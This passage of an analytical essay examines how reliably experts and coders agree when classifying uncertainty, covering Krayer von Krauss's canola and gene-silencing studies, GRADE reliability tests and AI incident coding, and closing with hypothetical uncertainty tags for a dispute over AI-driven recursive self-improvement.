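The same calculation for the silencing study uses 64 answers on thirteen items, 26 for "variability" and 38 for "epistemic". Pairs of experts who judged the same item disagreed 50.0% of the time, while pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole set would disagree 49.0% of the time, so alpha is about −0.02. Four of the items are the whole model and its three parts, which overlap with the other nine items, the single components. With the components alone, alpha is 0.08.

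These values are close to what coin tosses would give, so knowing that one canola expert called an uncertainty epistemic would be almost no help in predicting another expert's answer. Krayer von Krauss took the 5–2 majorities for crossing with wild relatives and for fitness as a sign that more research could reduce those uncertainties. He may be right, and the experts' earlier comments on the weak evidence about hybrids support him. But seven coin tosses split 5–2 or more unevenly about 45% of the time, so the votes add little support beyond the comments.

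The alphas are imprecise because the groups were small. If the one expert who dissented on weed and crop management had agreed with the other six, the canola alpha would have doubled to 0.15, still far below 0.667.

Part of the disagreement may also arise because experts were asked which nature was predominant. An expert who thinks an uncertainty is 55% variability and one who thinks it is 45% variability nearly agree, but they have to give opposite answers.

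### Measuring agreement on the level

A similar calculation is possible for levels in the silencing study, because Krayer von Krauss printed the scores for each of the nine components, along with their mean. The table below lists the scores and the mean separately, and its last column gives the average squared difference between two experts' scores. For siRNA, a type of small RNA molecule, the squared differences for the ten pairs of scores add up to 46, so the average is 4.6.

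| Component | Scores | Mean | Level in the thesis | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted-repeat DNA | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 3 | 1.0 | Statistical | 2.75 |
| Direct-repeat DNA | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3 | 2.2 | Scenario | 1.65 |
| Double-stranded or aberrant RNA | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 | 1.0 | Statistical | 3.00 |
| DNA–DNA interactions | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4.5 | 3.7 | Scenario | 0.90 |
| Recognition factors | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.8 | Recognised ignorance | 0.50 |
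| siRNA | 0, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.4 | Statistical | 4.60 |
| RNA–DNA interactions | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.2 | Scenario | 1.40 |
| Histone modification | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.6 | Statistical | 3.60 |
| DNA methylation | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.0 | Statistical | 1.00 |

The weighted average of the last column is 2.19. Two scores drawn at random from all 44 have an average squared difference of 3.87. Alpha is 1 − 2.19/3.87, or about 0.43. This calculation treats every step on the scale as equally large, so moving from an exact value to known probabilities counts as much as moving from a known range to an unknown one. That assumption is debatable, but it makes little difference, because a version of alpha that uses only the order of the scores also gives 0.43.

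The experts agreed much more on levels than on natures, but still too little to support even tentative conclusions by the usual standard. They agreed mostly on the extremes. Nobody scored DNA–DNA interactions or recognition factors below 3, or DNA methylation above 2.

The experts agreed much less about the structure of the model. The thesis prints twelve sets of scores for structure, three for the whole model and three for each of its parts, and their alpha is −0.16. The average of every set lies between 1.7 and 2.4, and alpha is always low when items differ so little. But the experts also disagreed within individual sets. When they scored how well scientists could identify the structure of the part that deals with a gene's position, they gave 0, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. By the verbal criteria, the expert who gave 0 thought that scientists knew the structure exactly, while the one who gave 3.5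 thought that they could not even rank the rival versions.

### One expert's effect on the result

Much of the disagreement about components came from expert 5, who gave siRNA and histone modification a 4 when nobody else went above 1. This is an inference, because the thesis lists each expert's scores in a separate table that doesn't name the components. Expert 5 gave one 0, four 3s and four 4s. Only four components received a 4 from anybody, so expert 5 must have given a 4 to each of them. By the same reasoning, the four 3s must belong to inverted repeats, direct repeats, double-stranded RNA and RNA–DNA interactions, and the 0 to DNA methylation.

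Without expert 5, alpha rises from 0.43 to 0.77, which would be enough for tentative conclusions. It would be wrong to report 0.77 as the scale's reliability, because removing the most unusual judge after seeing the answers nearly always raises alpha. But the increase does show that four of the five experts used the verbal criteria in quite similar ways.

The reason expert 5 differed is unclear. Krayer von Krauss thinks this expert may have had a different perspective on uncertainty. If his tables number the experts in the same order, expert 5 worked in a plant pathology laboratory and, unlike three of the others, did not list silencing as a speciality. Someone who knows less about siRNA might reasonably say that its range of values is unknown, but they would be describing their own knowledge instead of the field's. Expert 5's score of 0 for DNA methylation is evidence against a general tendency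 to give high scores.

The thesis reports the scores inconsistently. Its table of individual experts has 43 scores, while its table of components has the same 43 plus a score of 1. The missing score probably belongs to expert 3, because adding it gives the average of 1.8 that the thesis reports for that expert. The thesis also reports an average of 3.6 for expert 5, whose listed scores average 3.1. Neither error affects the alphas, which are calculated from the table of components.

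### What the averages hid

Krayer von Krauss averaged the scores for each component and assigned the corresponding level. siRNA averaged 1.4, so it was labelled statistical uncertainty. A policymaker who reads that label would think the probabilities are known, and would have no way of knowing that one expert in five could not give the limits of the range. Histone modification had the same problem.

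Three of the five experts scored DNA–DNA interactions at 4 or more, which means recognised ignorance, but the average was 3.7, so the interactions were classed as scenario uncertainty. Recognition factors averaged 3.75, which the thesis rounds to 3.8, and were classed as recognised ignorance. The two averages differ by 0.05, less than the effect of one expert changing a score by half a point.

The labels also follow no obvious rule. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have raised histone modification from 1.6 to 2, moving it to scenario uncertainty, and DNA–DNA interactions would have joined recognition factors under recognised ignorance. Rounding down would have kept recognition factors under scenario uncertainty. An analyst who has several experts' scores would do better to report them all, as Krayer von Krauss did in his table, and to omit the single label.

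The experts' five scores of 0 are also odd. By the verbal criteria, a 0 means that scientists know a component's exact value, yet determinism is supposed to be unattainable. The experts may have been very confident. Some may also have taken the question to be whether the process happens at all, since "value" is a strange word for something like histone modification, a chemical change to the proteins that package DNA.

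### Twelve scientists on vaccines for fish

In *Do uncertainty analyses reveal uncertainties?*, Gillund, Kjølberg and colleagues (2008) tried the matrix on a larger group in Norway. Krayer von Krauss co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent test. They used the matrix to ask twelve scientists, all of whom worked on fish vaccines or fish immunology, about DNA vaccines for farmed fish. These vaccines contain a loop of DNA that the fish's own cells read to make a protein from the disease agent. The questions covered the immune response, where the DNA goes in the fish's body, and what happens if it gets into the environment.

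*Mapping Uncertainties in Policy–Relevant Science* (Gillund, 2010), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, reports that the scientists found every element of the diagram uncertain. They described most of the uncertainties as gaps in knowledge that more research or better methods would fill. Only a few mentioned uncertainties that came from nature's complexity, and these were mainly about releasing the vaccine into the environment.

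This looks like better agreement than in the canola and silencing studies, but it may be the kind that alpha discounts. If scientists call nearly everything epistemic, they will agree most of the time without distinguishing one uncertainty from another. Alpha cannot be calculated from Gillund's summary, which does not give the number of scientists who chose each nature. Gillund suggests two reasons why scientists chose epistemic so often. DNA vaccines were new, and much about them was still unknown. Scientists also tend to assume that research will eventually reduce any uncertainty, though they cannot know this in advance.

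Gillund writes that some of the scientists did not quite understand the terms and others understood them differently, which led to "confusion and lack of consistency". The interviewers sometimes struggled to explain the theory. Gillund and colleagues add that the scientists had little experience discussing the aspects of uncertainty that numbers do not capture. Even so, many said the interview had given them new insights into the limits of knowledge in their field.

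Krayer von Krauss and Janssen (2005), in *Using the W&H integrated uncertainty analysis framework with non-initiated experts*, had similarly found that many concepts in the matrix, which they named after Walker and Harremoës, were unfamiliar to experts and "perhaps somewhat controversial". Explaining scenario uncertainty to experts can make it familiar, but those who think that any uncertainty can have a probability, as Cooke does, will still refuse to use that column as intended.

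Gillund thought examples from related technologies would have helped, and that the interviewers should have pressed the scientists to justify their answers. But an interviewer who explains too much may steer people towards particular answers, which the team had tried to avoid. High agreement after heavy coaching would show that the scientists had learned the interviewer's opinions, not necessarily that they could apply the categories.

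### Expert disagreement and coding unreliability

None of these studies separated disagreement about what the categories mean from disagreement about the state of knowledge. For example, a canola expert who has seen good data on the fertility of hybrids might tag the uncertainty as statistical, while one who has not might tag it as scenario uncertainty, even though both understand the categories in the same way. A decision maker should hear about this kind of expert disagreement.

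Suppose two experts have read the same paper and both believe that hybrid fertility lies between 50% and 90%, with no basis for saying which value is likelier. One calls this scenario uncertainty, and the other calls it statistical uncertainty because it is a range of numbers. They disagree only about what the columns mean. This is coding unreliability, and a decision maker can't learn anything about canola from it.

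Strictly speaking, inter-analyst reliability concerns only the second case, because it requires analysts to work from the same material. The experts in these interviews worked from their own knowledge, which differed because Krayer von Krauss chose them to represent a range of views. The alphas therefore measure how far the experts' tags agreed, and they probably understate how consistently people would apply the categories to the same material. The canola experts also had to recall what scientists had known five to seven years earlier. Many thought the data had improved since then, so some may have answered partly from what they knew in 2003.

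There is good evidence that some of the disagreement was about the science. The silencing experts gave detailed reasons for redrawing the diagram, and one canola expert pointed out that specialists disagree on what "fitness" means in a plant and how to measure it. In another study for the same thesis, Gillund and others had 62 Scandinavian scientists sort statements about the release of genetically modified crops. Thirty-two thought the environmental effects were unpredictable, while 25 thought the crops were useful and posed no unique risks. Everyone who worked in the industry held the second view, and no ecologist did. A panel's composition can therefore affect its tags, even if every member understands the categories perfectly.

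Neither group had a strong opinion on whether the uncertainties were irreducible, which may help explain why the alphas for nature were near zero. A scientist with no firm view who has to choose between variability and lack of knowledge may well answer differently on another day. Nobody interviewed the same expert twice, so the size of this effect is unknown.

There is also evidence that some of the disagreement was about the terms. The poker chips are a weak sign of this. Another sign is that one silencing expert called the effect of a gene's position an educated guess, but the scores didn't show the high level of uncertainty that Krayer von Krauss therefore expected for that part of the model. Gillund's account is the most direct evidence, because the interviewers heard the scientists using the terms in different ways.

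Nobody can tell from these data how much of the disagreement came from unreliable coding and how much from different views about canola, as Krayer von Krauss and colleagues acknowledged in their 2006 reply. The cause makes little immediate difference to someone who receives a completed matrix, because in either case another expert might well have marked other cells. It matters to anyone who wants to improve the matrix, because better definitions and training can reduce unreliable coding but will not and should not remove disagreement about canola.

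Krayer von Krauss began his project believing that, if he defined the levels well enough, experts could identify them in any case and describe them in terms everyone understood. He later called this "rather naive". He concluded that there will always be several perspectives on uncertainty and that an assessment can at most make them visible, which he thought useful for public deliberation. This conclusion goes further than his evidence. His twelve experts each had one interview and no training, and he expected assessors to be trained before they used the matrix, as was already happening at the Dutch environmental assessment agency. His results show that a short explanation is not enough, at least for the nature of an uncertainty. They do not show whether trained analysts with the same documents would do better, but the four silencing experts mostly agreed on the levels, which is some reason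 to think they might.

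## How much agreement do comparable rating schemes reach?

Krayer von Krauss's experts had little training and answered from their own knowledge. Their low agreement might be a fault of the matrix, or it might be normal when people put uncertainty into verbal categories. Medicine is the best comparison, because researchers there have given several raters the same documents and compared their ratings.

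Most of this work concerns GRADE, a scheme for rating how much confidence a body of medical evidence deserves. For each outcome, such as pain or death, the rater grades the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The rater then lowers the grade for problems in five domains: risk of bias (flaws in the studies' methods), inconsistent results, indirectness (such as measuring a stand-in for the outcome), imprecision, and publication bias.

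Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, tested a close variant of GRADE that a US government health agency uses. They gave exercises on antidepressants and arthritis drugs to 22 experienced reviewers. Two were from the agency and twenty were from nine research centres that prepare its reviews. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) trained students and members of the GRADE working group, which develops the scheme, and had them rate the same outcomes. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had experienced reviewers with no formal training in GRADE apply it to three reviews from their own centre. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, replaced most of the rater's judgement with a checklist and software.

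The table gives their results for the overall grade. Kappa and AC1 are both agreement statistics that, like alpha, correct for chance.

| Study | Raters | Items | Agreement on the overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkman and colleagues | 22 reviewers working alone | 10 outcomes | AC1 0.20 |
| Berkman and colleagues | The same reviewers in 11 pairs | 10 outcomes | AC1 0.24 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 10 students | 16 outcomes | Reliability of two raters: 0.31 by impression, 0.66 with GRADE |
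| Mustafa and colleagues | 15 members of the working group | 16 outcomes | Reliability of two raters: 0.27 by impression, 0.72 with GRADE |
| Hartling and colleagues | Two reviewers for each review | 51, 24 and 36 ratings | Kappa 0.44; 58% raw agreement; kappa 0.18 |
| Llewellyn and colleagues | Two researchers using the software | 28 or 29 meta-analyses (the paper gives both numbers) | Weighted kappa 0.79 |
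| Llewellyn and colleagues | One researcher using the software, one GRADE expert without it | 15 meta-analyses | Weighted kappa 0.11, then 0.35 after changes to the software |

Experienced reviewers can therefore agree almost as poorly as the canola experts did, even when they have identical information. The reviewers in the first study all had the same summary of the same trials.

### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

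The statistics in the table are not interchangeable. Berkman and colleagues found their best agreement on whether evidence from randomised trials was direct, with an AC1 of 0.73. But AC1 tends to be high when most answers fall into one category. For two categories, it takes the agreement expected by chance to be 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers in one of them. The two analysts who each tagged a random 90% of uncertainties as epistemic had 82% agreement and an alpha of about 0, but their AC1 would be (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.78.

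Alpha for directness is about 0.10, calculated from the published percentages on the assumption that all 22 reviewers answered all ten exercises. This is close to the 0.07 for the canola experts on nature. On that assumption, the reviewers chose "direct" 190 times and "indirect" 30 times, and 494 of the 2,310 pairs of answers to the same exercise disagree, or 21.4%. Pairs drawn at random from all the answers would disagree 23.7% of the time. The same counts give an AC1 of 0.72, which suggests that they are about right.

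Every trial compared the drugs head to head, so the reviewers had little to tell apart, and this result does not mean that they did badly. A test of the matrix needs a mix of clear and contrasting cases, or even good raters will have a low alpha.

### Following the steps instead of an impression

Mustafa and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a scheme can raise agreement. After two training exercises, their participants recorded an overall impression of the evidence for each of the 16 outcomes before grading it with the GRADE procedure. The raters' impressions agreed poorly despite the training, so training alone was not enough. The students reached almost as much agreement with GRADE as the people who develop it.

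Raters always applied GRADE second, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the evidence again. A different procedure with as many steps might have done just as well.

The reported figures of 0.66 and 0.72 also look better than they are, because they appear to describe the average of two raters. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

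*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If two students together reach 0.66, one student has a reliability of 0.49, and the formula predicts about 0.80 for four students. For the working group, 0.72 for two members implies 0.56 for one and predicts 0.84 for four. Mustafa and colleagues report 0.84 for four students and 0.79 for four members, which nearly match the predictions if the groups are swapped. The figures for three raters also fit if the groups are swapped. The published list probably swaps the two groups at some point.

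On this reading, alpha should be compared with the single-rater figures, because adding raters makes their average more stable without making any two of them agree more often. Using GRADE raised these figures from roughly 0.17 to roughly 0.5, a large improvement but still below the 0.667 needed for tentative conclusions.

Berkman and colleagues found much lower agreement among more experienced reviewers. Their ten exercises were deliberately hard, and six mixed trials with observational studies. Only one came with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of the separate studies' results, and the reviewers agreed well on that exercise. The agency also let each centre choose how to combine the domains into a grade.

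### Rules with numbers in them

A numerical rule helped reviewers agree in the consistency domain. Hartling and colleagues judged consistency partly by I², which measures how much studies' results differ beyond what chance would produce. As a rough guide, they called results inconsistent if I² was above 50% and consistent if it was below 20%. Kappa for consistency was 0.84 in their review of treatments for bronchiolitis (a chest infection in infants) and 0.79 in their review of pain relief after hip fractures, but only 0.37 in their review of shoulder surgery. Reviewers disagreed more where there was no meta-analysis, and hence no I².

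For precision, kappa was between 0.18 and 0.21 in all three reviews. The rater has to judge whether the range of plausible effects includes both worthwhile and worthless ones, but many areas of medicine have no agreed threshold for a worthwhile effect. Suppose a drug shortens hospital stays by between 0.1 and 0.9 days. Two reviewers can read this range in the same way and still rate it differently, because one thinks that any reduction matters and calls it precise, while the other thinks that only half a day or more matters and calls it imprecise.

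The matrix has a similar gap between statistical and scenario uncertainty, because Walker and colleagues require a credible basis for probabilities but give no test for whether a basis is credible.

Hartling and colleagues' reviewers also had trouble with the bottom of the scale. Some thought a single study was enough to rate the evidence "low" and reserved "very low" for no evidence at all. Analysts would disagree in the same way if some reserved recognised ignorance for cases where nothing is known and others used it whenever the list of outcomes is incomplete.

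Llewellyn and colleagues used the most rule-based method. Two of them separately answered a fixed list of questions about each meta-analysis, and a program converted the answers into probabilities for each grade. Their overall grades agreed well, but some of that agreement came from the program's weights. They often disagreed on whether a trial had reported its results selectively or lost too many patients, yet their ratings for risk of bias matched perfectly. They disagreed badly on whether the patients and treatments were relevant to the question, but agreement on indirectness was still 0.69 because the program gave most weight to the question about surrogate outcomes.

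Agreement between two users also did not mean that they would agree with an expert. When a researcher who had never used GRADE ran the program and an expert graded the same 15 reviews in the ordinary way, they differed on 12 of them. Llewellyn and colleagues then adjusted the program, partly because it had penalised inconsistent results too heavily, and the number of differing reviews fell to seven. They measured this improvement on the same 15 reviews they had used to adjust the program, and the final kappa of 0.35 has a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.87. Several of the remaining differences arose because the program added up small doubts that the expert had thought too minor to count.

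A flowchart built on the later rules for levels could have the same effect. Analysts would probably agree on the level more often, but readers would need to see the analysts' answers to the flowchart's questions to know what they had hesitated over.

Hartling and colleagues considered whether to set strict rules for their whole centre or to give general guidance and have reviewers reach a consensus in each review. They expected general guidance to produce more inconsistency, but thought that readers who knew how much the reviewers had agreed could judge how much the grade depended on opinion.

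### Talking it over

The 22 reviewers in Berkman and colleagues' test first worked alone, then each settled any differences with a colleague from the same organisation. Agreement tended to be higher between these pairs than between individual reviewers. AC1 rose from 0.23 to 0.47 for precision in randomised trials and from 0.51 to 0.70 for consistency, although with so few pairs the confidence intervals overlap.

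The effect of discussion varied greatly between exercises. In one, four trials of serious infections among patients taking arthritis drugs pointed in different directions and found no significant difference. Of the 22 reviewers, 41% called the results consistent, 36% inconsistent and 23% unknown. After discussion, ten of the eleven pairs called them consistent. In another exercise, reviewers judged whether a trial that measured suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts and scores on a scale was direct evidence about suicidality. They split 12 to 10, and after discussion the pairs split 5 to 6. Discussion apparently helped when a reviewer had overlooked something, but hardly at all when the guidance left the question open.

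For the overall grade, agreement rose only from 0.20 to 0.24, and Mustafa and colleagues found no improvement from consensus ratings. Two analysts who complete a matrix together may therefore correct slips without coming much closer to what another pair would write.

Teams that report their own agreement on GRADE often do better than these tests. *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain*, a review of an electrical needle treatment, reports a kappa of 0.85, with 94% raw agreement. Its reviewers used a counting rule under which, for example, two or three serious problems meant a rating of "low". *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* reports kappas of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00 between one reviewer and each of three colleagues. Colleagues share habits and conventions, and teams may be more likely to publish good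 figures than bad ones, so these results are a poor guide to how well two separate organisations would agree on the same evidence.

### Pedigree scores and the TRUST tool

Pedigree scoring has a closer historical link to the matrix, since the Dutch environmental assessment agency uses the two together. Van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues explain in *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (2008) that the verbal descriptions of each score are meant to reduce arbitrariness. For "empirical basis", the scale runs from 0 for crude speculation to 4 for a large sample of direct measurements.

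*Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory* (Weidema, 1998) tested a table of this type for life-cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental burdens of a product from raw materials to waste. Seven people scored the same ten datasets, spending an average of less than ten minutes on each. They gave the same score in most cases, and most deviations were between neighbouring scores. Fewer than 10% of all scores deviated in a way that affected the overall assessment of a dataset.

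These are good results for so little effort, but they are raw percentages, and chance alone produces a lot of agreement if most datasets are of similar quality. Weidema also traced the causes of the deviations and rewrote the matrix and its explanations accordingly. A test of the uncertainty matrix could easily do the same.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues then apply the uncertainty matrix itself to the health risks of fine particles in the air. They place eight sources of uncertainty in its cells and state that the placement reflects their own judgement. Uncertainty about which kinds of particle cause harm appears in the rows for expert judgement, model structure and parameters. They conclude from the table that statistical methods alone are not enough for this problem, and that conclusion would hold even if several sources were moved to different cells. Because they produced a single table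 jointly, it cannot be used to measure agreement between analysts.

In health economics, TRUST resembles the matrix more closely than GRADE does, because it sorts uncertainties by their source (such as bias or imprecision) and by the part of the model they affect. *Development and Validation of the TRansparent Uncertainty ASsessmenT (TRUST) Tool* (2019) reports that stakeholders found it feasible and valuable, but users can find a tool feasible and valuable and still classify the same uncertainty differently. In *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines*, three investigators used TRUST on studies of vaccination for elderly people in Spain. They first merged the existing guidance into one set of definitions, then reviewed each study independently and agreed by discussion on the most relevant uncertainties. Agreeing on definitions first is sensible, but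 the later consensus does not show how much the definitions helped. Comparing the investigators' separate lists before the discussion would have shown this with almost no extra work.

### From grades to kinds

Most of these schemes rate quality on an ordered scale, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Llewellyn and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close. With four grades, "high" against "moderate" counts as 1 − (1/3)², or 89% of full agreement. The matrix's levels are also ordered, so partial credit is reasonable for them. But on the nature dimension there is nothing between epistemic and variability, and the locations have no order, so any mismatch on those two dimensions counts as full disagreement.

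Adding raters also improves reliability less for unordered categories than for ordered levels. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the alphas from Krayer von Krauss's tables gives a rough guide. For the levels of the silencing components, where alpha was 0.43, the average rating of five experts would have a reliability of about 0.79. For nature in the canola study, where alpha was 0.07, it would take about 53 experts, an impractical number, for the share who said "epistemic" to reach a reliability of 0.80.

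Fewer categories would not solve the problem either. Precision has only two possible answers, yet it had the most consistently low agreement in Hartling and colleagues' reviews. Nature in the 2003 matrix also has only two possible answers. The successful ratings all had a way to settle the answer, such as a number to look up or a question about the study's design. For nature, analysts could do the equivalent by declaring the model and the kinds of research that count, as Young's argument already suggests.

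GRADE shares the matrix's problem with assigning locations. One of Berkman and colleagues' reviewers rated the risk of bias as high because there was only one observational study, although under the agency's guide that limitation belonged under consistency. Several others were unsure which domain should cover differences in how studies had measured an outcome. These reviewers saw the limitation but put it in the wrong column, and the traffic-safety criterion could end up in three different rows of the matrix in the same way. Since an experienced reviewer missed the guide's rule, a precedence rule for locations would also need worked examples and practice. Berkman and colleagues likewise ask for more examples and more training on the awkward cases.

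One advantage of the matrix over GRADE is that it keeps its three tags separate, whereas GRADE raters must merge the domains into one grade. In Berkman and colleagues' test, raters agreed less on that overall grade than on most of the separate domains. However, two analysts describe an uncertainty in the same way only if all three tags match. If they matched 80% of the time on each dimension, independently, they would give the same full description only 51% of the time (0.8³).

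The medical tests also gave every rater the same list of things to rate. Llewellyn and colleagues specified the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome for each review beforehand, so that both users would judge the same question. Analysts who use the matrix have to find the uncertainties themselves. Two analysts may list different ones, or one may split a doubt into two entries and the other into five. Agreement on the tags can be calculated only for entries on both lists, which are likely to be the obvious ones.

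## Would two analysts tag the same AI risk dispute the same way?

Two analysts would probably not agree on all three dimensions, but there is no known published test in which several people separately classified disputes about AI risk by type of uncertainty. The nearest evidence comes from people who sort AI incidents into categories, and from a study in which language models sorted the reasons experts disagree.

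### How well coders agree on AI incidents

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children. Two members of the team coded incidents separately. On a random sample of 150, their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (the mechanism most directly involved). Where the reports did not confirm harm, coders could flag a plausible worst case, and kappa for these flags was only 0.58.

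The failure mode is the code most like a location tag. In one incident, a school's weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded the detector's mistake because their rule is to choose the most proximal mechanism. But they consider that mistake ordinary and attribute the severity to the response procedure, which did not require anyone to check the alarm before armed police responded. A coder without the rule could reasonably have chosen the procedure. Agreement was lowest where the boundary between categories is contested, for example between improper and malicious use.

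A high average reliability score can hide a category that coders apply differently. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) reports an average alpha of 0.94 for two coders, but only 0.43 for the AI recruitment category. The coders did not disagree about the incidents, but one put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment and the other put them under supervision.

Engineers labelled more consistently when the categories were concrete causes. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), they sorted failures of the services that run AI models into four causes, such as infrastructure or model configuration. They first refined a rulebook on a pilot set. When they labelled 31 incidents a second time, kappa was 0.89.

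Raters can also agree when they use an ordered scale. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes 16 volunteers who rated reports of AI evaluations, with two people rating each item in the reliability sample. The two raters gave the same score in 333 of 390 cases, and alpha was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for the other. This is encouraging for the matrix's levels, which are also ordered, but the volunteers were rating documents and did not have to judge what might happen in the future.

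Language models can also act as coders, but they may draw boundaries differently from human coders. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used one in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* to match incident reports to a precisely worded question about how chatbots respond to users who seek support over self-harm. Three of its 12 full matches for 2025 were reports of safety tests, which a human coder might have left out because testers are not seeking support. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of its authors tagged five security incidents, and the tags they shared averaged 71% of all the tags they used. With ChatGPT the overlap fell to about 55%, but that was a 2024 model.

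All these figures probably overstate how well outside analysts would agree on an AI risk dispute, because the coders usually belonged to the team that wrote the categories. Some teams also spent a long time refining their categories. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) reports nine rounds of annotation on 39 incidents, with alpha used to help identify contentious definitions.

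Most coders also read about events that had already happened, whereas a dispute concerns events that may never happen. Some of the definitions of "incident" compared in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) include unrealised harm, and others exclude it. Descriptions of future harm can also be vague. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks taken from published documents, 136 of 1,725 entries lacked the information needed to code who or what causes the risk, whether on purpose, and when. Others were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", and many disputes start from a phrase like that.

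### How language models sorted expert disagreements

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) came closest to a direct test. It used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often discuss AI, into premises. Two models separately compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, looked for claims that could not both be true, and sorted each conflict into one of five types: current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. A third model made the final decision.

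For existential risk, 40% of the root conflicts (those that would remain if the speakers settled the others) concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Koçak and colleagues report that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced their disagreement mainly to causal models and forecasts. The project produced little convergence.

Where both models had found the same conflict, they gave it the same type in 83% to 87% of cases. If the models used the five types about as often as the final list of root conflicts does, they would agree on 28% of existential-risk conflicts by chance, and agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.79. The paper does not make clear whether the percentages compare the two models with each other or with the third model's list.

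Both models found the conflict in only 74% of the existential-risk cases. If the 85% figure for type compares the two models, they found a conflict and gave it the same type in about 63% of cases (0.74 × 0.85). Two analysts who write their own lists of uncertainties would face the same problem, because one may list an uncertainty that the other misses.

Koçak and colleagues do not report whether people agree on the types. Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but accepting a finished answer is easier than producing the same one independently. One student had listed the computer scientist Andrew Ng's view that AI would increase inequality as a separate conclusion, while the models had included it in another argument. The student expected human raters to differ over such things too.

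The published example on existential risk shows how conflict types can overlap. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argues that well-behaved AI systems could be used against rogue ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answers both points with the same premise, that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The models labeled the first conflict causal and the second factual. Both depend on whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure, so a human coder might well record a single conflict and label it a forecast.

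A few conflicts fitted none of the five types, including some over whether a probability estimate or a kind of evidence is a valid reason for belief. Koçak and colleagues classed these under values and acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreement about the world from disagreement about what counts as a reason. The second kind matters a great deal to anyone using the matrix, because it affects whether an uncertainty is tagged as statistical or scenario.

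Analysts are likely to disagree often. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds and found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power than about some other risks. These subjects have no historical base rates, which makes subjective estimates hard to calibrate. The experts were ranking dangers, not tagging uncertainties, but an analyst deciding whether a probability is credible will lack the same base rates.

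### First illustration: will AI research by AI accelerate itself?

The tags in this illustration and the next are hypothetical examples of what two careful analysts might write after reading the same paper with the 2003 definitions at hand.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could speed up its own development without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. In the simplest version that they calibrate, the loop speeds up if

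(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with an index of benchmark results from the research organisation Epoch AI. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the difference between the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Opus 4.8.

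Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the current value at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since an early coding model, which works out to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating itself yet, but that the value is rising. They say they have "almost no evidence" on the middle term.

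Suppose an economist and a regulator fill in the matrix for this dispute. The economist uses the simplest model and accepts degrees of belief as probabilities. The regulator uses a wider model that includes the AI companies' finances, and she accepts only probabilities based on recorded observations.

| Uncertainty | The economist's tags | The regulator's tags |
|---|---|---|
| How much one more point of capability adds to research effort | Parameter. Statistical, because surveys and judgement support a rough distribution. Epistemic, because companies could run experiments. | Parameter. Scenario, because the surveys are self-reports. Epistemic, for the economist's reason. |
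| Whether better algorithms keep paying off if training compute stops growing | Model structure. Scenario, because two formulas are plausible. Epistemic. | The same three tags |
| How much compute developers will be able to buy and power | Input, because the simplest model holds compute fixed. Scenario. Variability, because it depends on markets and politics. | Model structure, because AI revenue pays for compute in the wider model. Scenario. Epistemic, because data on budgets would show how strong the link is. |
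| How far developers will hand research over to AI | Input. Scenario. Epistemic, because companies could publish their figures. | Input. Scenario. Variability, because people have not yet made these choices. |

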